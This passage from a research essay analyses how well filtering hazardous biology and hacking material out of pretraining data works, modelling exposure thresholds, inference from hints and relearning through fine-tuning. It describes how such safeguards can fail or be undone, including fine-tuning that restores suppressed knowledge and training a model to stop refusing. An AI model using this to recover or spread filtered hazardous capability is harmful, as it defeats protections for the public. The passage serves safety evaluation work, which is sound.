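O'Brien and colleagues come closer to controlling the number of exposures in their fine-tuning experiments. They trained their filtered models on two passes through 24,453 scientific papers containing the proxy knowledge, for a total of 305 million tokens. The collection included the papers that experts had used to write the test questions.

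O'Brien and colleagues stress in a summary of the work that the filtered models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model had been before any fine-tuning. An alternative safeguard, applied to an already trained unfiltered model, failed after only a little of the same fine-tuning. Apparently, the filtered models had never learned much of the subject, whereas the other model had only learned to suppress it.

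The model saw each paper only twice, although other papers in the collection may repeat some of its facts. Two exposures were not enough to close the gap, even in a short run that left little time to forget. This supports the view that a handful of documents is too few, at least for this model size and for a test of real technical knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if the experts had published which paper each question came from.

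Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model needed 100,000 tokens to catch up on medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as much text without closing the gap. The models and subjects differ, but the main reason for the contrast is probably that Glarou and Jaggi measured loss, which can fall long before a model can answer questions about a field.

### Hints in harmless papers

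A document usually either states a trivia fact or omits it. But according to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), hazardous and benign technical knowledge share "vocabulary, concepts, and causal structures". A harmless paper can therefore contain part of a hazardous fact. Rathi and Radford also mention that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed absent from their training data.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no training document states. They gave five famous cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and others that kept their real names, such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. The cities with real names were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that no single example would identify it.

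After about 5,000 examples per city, each seen once, the models named the correct city 56% of the time (City 50337 was Paris). They could also use what they had inferred, for instance to choose a food typical of the city's country. They did this without written reasoning or any of the examples in the prompt.

Another task shows that models can combine many pieces of weak evidence. Each training example was a single coin flip, and the models had to learn whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Treutlein and colleagues could identify which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave afterwards, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

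GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. On three of them it was no better at predicting new examples of the training task, so its advantage seems to come from better inference. The two models may differ in design as well as size, so this is only suggestive evidence that inference improves with scale.

Hazardous facts should be harder to infer than hidden cities. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and only had to match the clues to it, whereas a model trained on filtered data may have learned nothing that matches the clues. (The models also learned arithmetic rules as unusual as x + 883, so they can do more than recognize familiar things.) Real papers also rarely contain thousands of clues to one fact in a uniform format. Treutlein and colleagues thought that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety,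 but current models are far more capable.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examined whether models can use facts from earlier training to make sense of examples they see later. It also describes experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that had proved reliable than from unreliable ones. If the same is true in pretraining, models may learn more from a hint in a scientific paper than from the same hint in a forum post.

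A model can infer facts that no training document states, which weakens any argument that relies on counting the documents that state a fact. Suppose a filter removes every page that gives a lighthouse's opening year. If one remaining page says that the lighthouse closed in 1950 and another says that it was then 80 years old, a model can still infer that it opened in 1870, with no exposures to that fact. The filter would keep both pages because neither gives the opening year.

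O'Brien and colleagues' results put a rough limit on how much this matters for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filtered models still trained on plenty of general biology, yet scored about 25% when they couldn't compare the options, so they did not infer much of what the filter had removed. But the keyword list also removed many harmless documents, some of which probably contained hints. A more precise filter would do less damage to useful science but leave more hints.

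### What a model already knows

The exposure threshold for technical facts may fall faster with model size than the threshold for birthplaces, because larger models know more background in most fields, and background hardly helps with birthplaces. For example, a piano tuner's note might read "narrow each fifth by about two cents". A model that knows some music theory only has to learn the number, while a model that doesn't know that a fifth is an interval, or that a cent is a hundredth of a semitone, has to learn that too before it can use the note.

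Lu and colleagues' results on company records are indirect evidence that background knowledge helps models learn new facts, since learning one fact could make a closely related one easier to learn. Chang and colleagues' models gained no more from seeing a passage late in training than from seeing it early, although they had learned more by then. But the passages were about invented things, so background knowledge had less chance to help.

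Filtered models keep most of the relevant background knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the proxy papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. O'Brien and colleagues think the small remaining gap may reflect missing background knowledge.

A filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters could therefore understand most of a residual document, but two passes through thousands of them did not bring it up to the unfiltered model's level. At this size, the model seems to have trouble retaining technical facts rather than understanding them. Developers also can't remove the background knowledge without losing the useful science that filters are meant to keep.

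### Facts that are useful only together

Knowing one fact about piano restoration doesn't enable anyone to restore a piano. If a job requires m facts and a model knows each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it knows them all is p^m. For a job that requires ten facts:

| Chance of knowing each fact | Chance of knowing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
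| 95% | 60% |

A model at the exposure threshold for every fact has almost no chance of knowing the whole set. To have an even chance, it must know each fact with about 93% probability, which takes many more exposures. This supports the less worried view, because the few documents that a filter misses are far less likely to teach a complete procedure than a single fact.

Needing several facts at once also makes the change with model size more abrupt. When the chance of knowing each of ten facts rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of knowing all ten rises more than fivefold. A developer who sees only modest gains on single-fact questions could miss this.

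But the calculation probably exaggerates the protection. If one document states all ten facts, a model is more likely to learn them together. A model that reasons well can also infer some of the missing facts from those it knows, and the person asking may already know the others. A model that knows only two of the facts would still help someone who is missing just those two.

Knowing facts is different from being able to use them. Treutlein and colleagues' models were weak at combining what they had inferred. When a question required applying one inferred arithmetic rule to the result of another, the models beat the baseline by only 6%.

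Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, saw a similar difference in a much stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained it further in biology to find out how dangerous it could become. It answered long written questions very well but remained well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though they had trained it specifically for that task. A test of facts can therefore overstate a model's practical ability.

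### Many facts in one document

The invented biographies in exposure experiments each state five or six facts in a handful of sentences. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning average about 6,000 tokens, so one paper can expose a model to dozens of facts.

Suppose a missed piano manual states 50 facts, and one exposure gives a small model a 2% chance of learning each fact and a large model a 10% chance. On average, the small model learns one fact and the large model learns five. Both will probably learn at least one fact, even though neither is likely to learn any particular one. Thresholds for single facts don't capture this, because they apply to a fact chosen in advance.

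Papers also tend to repeat their main findings, for example in the abstract, results and discussion. Schwarzschild and colleagues' work on invented secrets suggests that a model learns little from a repeat it can copy from earlier in the same text. But O'Brien and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a typical paper would span about three of them. The model can't look back from the discussion to an abstract in an earlier sequence, so one paper may supply several useful exposures to its main finding.

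The useful material in technical text seems concentrated in a small part of it. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, mostly from the proxy papers, and estimated how much each token affected the model's answers to the biology test. Retraining the model without the most influential tenth of the tokens raised its loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with only 0.003 when they left out a random tenth.

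The 21-fold difference suggests that much of the text is repetitive or has little to do with the test. The influential tokens might lie in a few dense documents or be scattered through many, and some may have helped the model with the style of the questions more than with the facts. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat all missed documents alike, since one dense paper could teach more than many pages that mention the subject in passing.

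Long technical documents should also be easier for filters to catch. A long paper on a hazardous subject is more likely to use two terms from a keyword list, and O'Brien and colleagues' classifier discards a document if any section scores above the threshold. The documents that get through are probably shorter than average or written in unusual terms, which partly offsets the danger of long ones.

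### Filtered models above 7 billion parameters

None of this settles whether much larger models learn technical facts from the documents a filter misses. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss-120b's training data with the hazard filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities that was trained without that cut. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing requests so that refusals would not hide its knowledge. The two models performed about equally well in biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect.

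The research on trivia predicts roughly this outcome. BLOOM-176B's accuracy on quiz questions fell by about 10 points for every tenfold drop in the number of relevant documents. At that rate, halving the documents would lower accuracy by only about 3 points, and removing 98% of them would lower it by about 17. The comparison shows that halving the biology text is not enough, but it is not a good test of a filter with high recall. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

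*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the removal of data about a different hazard, cyberattacks, from the training data of a far larger model, with nearly 3 trillion parameters. On a test of exploiting real software flaws run by Moonshot, the Chinese AI company that built the model, it solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The removal therefore eliminated less than a fifth of the improvement over K3.

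The announcement from Moonshot's Kimi brand describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more post-training, so the result doesn't test pretraining filtering. Hacking also depends heavily on programming skill, which a model can practise on harmless tasks. The result is a clear example of a hazardous ability that can grow without much hazardous text, but it is weak evidence about biology, where a model may need specific facts it can't work out by practice.

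*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that filtering out a whole field of science gives more lasting protection than filtering out a niche topic, as one would expect if models can piece together a niche topic from related text. The paper leaves open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter, and whether larger, more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering.

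## What a small filtered model can miss

To judge whether a filter is good enough, a developer has to compare the number of exposures it leaves with the number a model needs. If m documents in the raw corpus state a fact and the filter's recall is r, the residual documents supply about

k = m(1 − r)

exposures, counting one per document. For a model with exposure threshold T, a simple estimate is

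chance of learning the fact = 1 / (1 + T/k)

The chance is one half when k equals T, by definition of the threshold. It is roughly k/T when k is much smaller than T and approaches 1 when k is much larger.

Suppose that 500 documents state a lighthouse's opening year and that the filter's recall is 98%, so 10 documents remain. A small proxy model needs 100 exposures and the full-sized model needs 10. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the examples that follow.)

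| Model and corpus | Documents stating the fact | Exposure threshold | Documents left | Chance of learning | Recall needed for a 9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | 100 | 10 | 9% | 98% |
| Large, same corpus | 500 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 99.8% |
| Large, four times as many documents | 2,000 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 99.95% |
| Threshold unchanged, four times as many documents | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 29% | 99.5% |

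The chance depends only on the ratio of k to T. In the third row, the threshold is a tenth as high and there are four times as many documents, so the share the filter misses has to shrink 40-fold, from 2% to 0.05%.

If the rate that Gu and colleagues measured on invented biographies holds, a model about seven times as large, trained on the same text, would need a tenth as many documents to learn a fact. If the larger model were trained on four times as much text, it would have to be about 25 times as large to get the same reduction.

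Such high recall is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a filter misses at most 0.2% of hazardous documents, a developer would have to test it on about 1,500 representative ones and find no misses. For 0.05%, the number is about 6,000.

### How steep the curve is

Some empirical evidence supports a curve of this kind. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters to list scholarly references on 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and accurate. Quality followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and the number of papers on the topic. These two variables explained 60% of the variation across all the models and 74% to 94% within each family. The formula above has the same shape if T falls as a power of model size. However, Smith and colleagues say their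 data are consistent with this curve but don't rule out others. Also, a new paper on a topic usually adds new facts instead of repeating old ones.

The steepness is less certain. A more general formula is

chance of learning the fact = 1 / (1 + (T/k)^s)

where a higher s means a steeper curve. The example uses s = 1. Lu and Zhang's small model, which went from 20% to 80% correct between about 10 and 100 exposures, implies an s of about 1.2. BLOOM-176B's rise from 25% at 10 documents to 55% at 10,000 implies only about 0.2. One likely reason for the difference is that quiz questions mix easy and hard facts, and averaging over many thresholds flattens the curve.

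With s at 0.2, the small model has a 39% chance of learning the opening year and the large model still has a 50% chance. The small model is then much less misleading, but better filtering also helps less. Raising recall from 98% to 99.8% lowers the large model's chance only to 39%, instead of 9%. A developer who doesn't know how hard a fact is to learn should probably expect a result between these two cases.

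### When the misses are uneven

The estimate assumes that a filter misses every kind of document equally often. Suppose it instead catches 99% of papers but only half of lecture transcripts. If transcripts make up about 2% of all hazardous documents, overall recall is still 98%. But if a fact is stated in 400 papers and 100 transcripts, the filter leaves about 54 documents, and the large model has an 84% chance of learning the fact, compared with 35% for the small one. If all 500 documents are papers, the filter leaves about five, and the chances fall to 33% and 5%.

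Clustering therefore makes a model much more likely to learn some facts, even though it can lower the average number learned. If ten facts have 10 exposures each, the large model learns five of them on average. If all 100 exposures concern one fact, it almost certainly learns that fact but none of the others. Clustering can also raise the average if models learn nothing below some minimum number of exposures. A model that needs at least 50 exposures to learn a fact would learn none of the ten when the exposures are spread evenly, but could well learn the one with 100.

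A model can answer a question correctly in one language but not in another, which can hide what it has learned. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* planted invented facts in English and Arabic text and compared how much an exposure in each language improved answers in the other. On average, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9% of one in the language of the question for a model with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% for one with 7 billion, though the difference between the two sizes is within the noise. If the 10 documents about the lighthouse are all in Arabic and each is worth 5.9% of an English one, the large model has a 50% chance of answering in Arabic but only 6% in English, so a developer who tests only in English would probably miss that it had learned the fact.

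The barrier is probably lower between languages that share more vocabulary. In the same study, models trained on two copies of English with separate tokens transferred no facts from one copy to the other. When the copies shared half of each token's learned representation, an exposure in one was worth 83% of an exposure in the other.

Duplicates make the result of filtering vary more. Suppose the 500 documents are 50 pages with 10 copies each, and the filter treats identical copies alike. It still leaves 10 documents on average, but has a 36% chance of leaving none. Removing duplicates leaves an average of one document, which cuts the large model's chance to 9% and the small one's to 1%. The formula may also overstate the danger of copies, since models learn to answer questions better from differently worded documents than from identical ones.

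If a task requires two facts and each model learns them independently, the large model has a 25% chance of knowing both and the small one 0.8%. The absolute risk falls, but the ratio between the models rises from about 5 to 30, so the small model is an even worse guide to what the large one knows.

Hints in harmless documents, by contrast, raise the absolute risk. Suppose the text a filter keeps contains clues worth five exposures to the opening year. Then k is 15 instead of 10, and the large model's chance rises from 50% to 60%. Even a perfect filter would leave that chance at 33%, so improving the filter's recall could not lower it to 9%.

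### Two readings of a null result

Suppose that a small filtered model can't answer any questions about the hazardous facts. This may mean that the filter left too little text to teach them, or that it left enough to teach a larger model but the small one absorbed too little of it. Under the estimate, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the proxy's exposure threshold. If the filter left 10 documents on each of 20 facts, and the model learns each fact independently, the chances are:

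| Proxy's exposure threshold | Chance of learning each fact | Chance of learning none of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 82% |

A score of zero from the first model would be strong evidence that fewer documents remain. From the last, it would be almost worthless.

Testing an unfiltered model of the same size is a useful first check. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford tested their smaller models on medical questions, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had helped. If the unfiltered model fails too, the test can't detect the effect of filtering. Success shows that a small model can do the task, but not how it responds to a few documents. In the lighthouse example, the unfiltered small model has an 83% chance of learning the year from 500 documents, and the filtered one has a 9% chance. The filter looks excellent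 on the small model, but the large filtered model still has a 50% chance of learning the year.

A small proxy model may fail to learn hazardous facts because the filter removed most documents containing them, or because the model is too small to learn from the few that remain. To tell which, a developer can add harmless invented facts to the proxy's training data at the exposure counts of concern. If the proxy learns many of the invented facts it saw 10 times but none of the hazardous ones, the filter probably left fewer than 10 useful exposures to each hazardous fact. If it learns neither kind, the developer can't tell whether the filter worked and needs a larger proxy or another method.

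One such method is to search the filtered corpus directly, much as Gu, Jedidi and Lin searched for documents that answered quiz questions. This doesn't depend on what any model learns, but it requires a list of the hazardous facts, and the search can miss the same unusual wordings that the filter missed.

More sensitive questions can also reveal partial learning, since a model can stop giving an exact number but still answer as if it were large. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false posts reporting 183 charges for deliberately lit fires, when the true number was 24. As training continued, replies giving the figure of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but answers on the wrong side of cutoffs of 50 and 100 rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text were wrong 68 times, so the posts explain only part of this.

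A small proxy also makes it hard to compare filters. If a filter's recall rises from 98% to 99%, the large model's chance of learning the opening year drops from 50% to 33%, while the small model's drops from 9% to 5%. With 100 test facts, the small model's four-point difference could easily be chance. Smith and colleagues' curve is likewise steepest in the middle and nearly flat at the bottom, where the smallest models mostly produce made-up references from a template.

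### A test with planted facts

Researchers could measure exposure thresholds directly by planting invented facts at known counts in the training data of several model sizes. One version would work like this:

1. Invent 4,000 harmless facts, such as the opening years of lighthouses that don't exist, and write each in many different wordings.
2. Randomly assign 500 facts to each of eight groups, with 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 exposures, and scatter the exposures through ordinary text.
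3. Train models of the same design at five or more sizes on the same corpus. Then repeat the runs with a corpus that grows with the model.
4. Ask closed-book questions about every fact, and record the probability of the right answer as well as the answer itself.
5. Fine-tune each model lightly and ask again.

With 500 facts in a group, the margin of error on a score of 9% is about 2.5 percentage points. At 100 tokens per insertion, the planted text totals about 72 million tokens, less than 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus.

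The group with no exposures is essential because invented facts can be easier to guess than they look. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, models that had never seen the facts scored 34% on four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25%. On a second set, about invented people with common names, they scored 60%. The study also inserted documents at random, so facts meant to have 20 exposures typically had about 15 to 25. Researchers who care about small counts should insert an exact number of documents for each fact.

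Researchers need to distinguish facts that a model stored before fine-tuning from facts it learns during fine-tuning. They could teach the question format with half of the planted facts and test the model on the other half. If accuracy improves on facts with 10 earlier exposures but not on facts with none, the model had stored something that the first test missed. Researchers could then give the model one additional exposure to every fact and compare how quickly it learns the facts with and without earlier exposures.

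Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on a mix that was half biology. A model that had learned biology and then had it suppressed caught up with the unfiltered model after 13 million tokens of biology, while the filtered models needed 85 million to 92 million. This gap suggests that the suppressed model still had hidden knowledge of biology. The gap was much smaller in Rathi and Radford's largest models, where undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing suppression. Either their document filter let a lot of medical knowledge through, or relearning speed also depends on other things, such as how quickly a model picks up the style of medical papers.

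The main obstacle is computing time. In the cross-lingual study, each training run took 24 GPU-hours for a 360-million-parameter model and at least 12,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, researchers can run several experiments in one training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into the training of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments. A developer could therefore probably plant facts in a full-sized run without harming the model. The result would come too late to choose that model's filter, but it would show how well the proxy had predicted the outcome and help the developer choose the next model's filter.

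### Parts that researchers have already run

No study covers the whole design, but several come close. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of seven sizes, from 137 million to 3 billion parameters, on 58 billion tokens. They first removed text containing any of their 28,108 test facts, which came from Wikidata, then inserted each fact between 10 and 10,000 times. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions up to a peak and then fell, eventually below that of a model with no insertions. The peak came at fewer insertions for larger models and at more insertions for larger corpora.

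Both trends match what other studies found for exposure thresholds, but the peak marks the point where more repetition starts to reduce accuracy. At 10,000 insertions, the corpus contained 281 million formulaic sentences, perhaps 5% of all its text, which may be why accuracy collapsed. Lv and colleagues predicted the peak for larger models from a trend across several small ones, which developers can't do with a single proxy run.

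Bordt and Pawelczyk tested invented facts in models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the smallest was less accurate than the others. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they adjusted the number of insertions during training to keep the probability of the answers rising steadily. After about 6.5 million tokens of paraphrases for each of four texts, it got 25% of the answers right. That is far more text than a filter would leave, but they were not looking for the minimum. Their experiment with real test questions is more informative about small counts. Inserting questions with their answers four times raised accuracy by about one point, and inserting them 144 times raised it by 19. The effect was larger in larger models.

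The cross-lingual study planted facts 0, 20, 100 and 1,000 times at both model sizes but reported a full learning curve only for the smaller. The same data could probably yield a threshold for each size. Wei and colleagues cover lower counts in Hubble, but at only two sizes. Huang and colleagues varied frequency across five sizes but planted tasks instead of facts.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) used 32 training runs to measure the effect of a single training example, with the comparisons fixed in advance. One of its examples was a true story, and the training corpus turned out to contain an article that named the story's subject 25 times. A test of one exposure therefore needs invented facts, because the corpus may already contain real ones.

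### Which results would support each view

If Shilov and colleagues are right, the exposure threshold keeps falling as models grow, until it reaches the number of exposures that filters leave. In the test, large models would learn many facts with 3 to 30 exposures that small models miss. The strongest support would be seeing this even when the corpus grows with the model. A constant threshold would support a weaker version of their view, since a larger corpus can still contain more documents that the filter missed.

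For Rathi and Radford's view, the relevant result is the gap between facts with many exposures and facts with few. In the lighthouse example, these are the 500 exposures of an unfiltered model and the 10 of a filtered one. According to the estimate, the gap changes with the threshold as follows:

| Exposure threshold | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 5 |
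| 1,000 | 33% | 1% | 32 |
| 100 | 83% | 9% | 74 |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 91% | 9 |

If larger models have lower thresholds, filtering appears to work better as models grow, and then worse. The gap is widest when T equals the square root of m × k, which is about 71 here. Rathi and Radford thought this reversal was possible in much larger models, although they measured the gap in computation instead of correct answers. A gap that kept widening up to the largest models tested would support their view over that range, but the filtered model's chance of knowing the fact rises in every row.

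If a handful of documents is too few for any model, models of every size should do about as well on facts with 1 to 10 exposures as on facts with none, both before and after fine-tuning. The threshold could still fall at first as models grow, as long as it levelled off well above 10. If it levelled off at 60, for example, a filtered model of any size would have at most a 14% chance of learning the opening year from 10 documents. The developer would then need better recall only if larger corpora contained more documents about the lighthouse.
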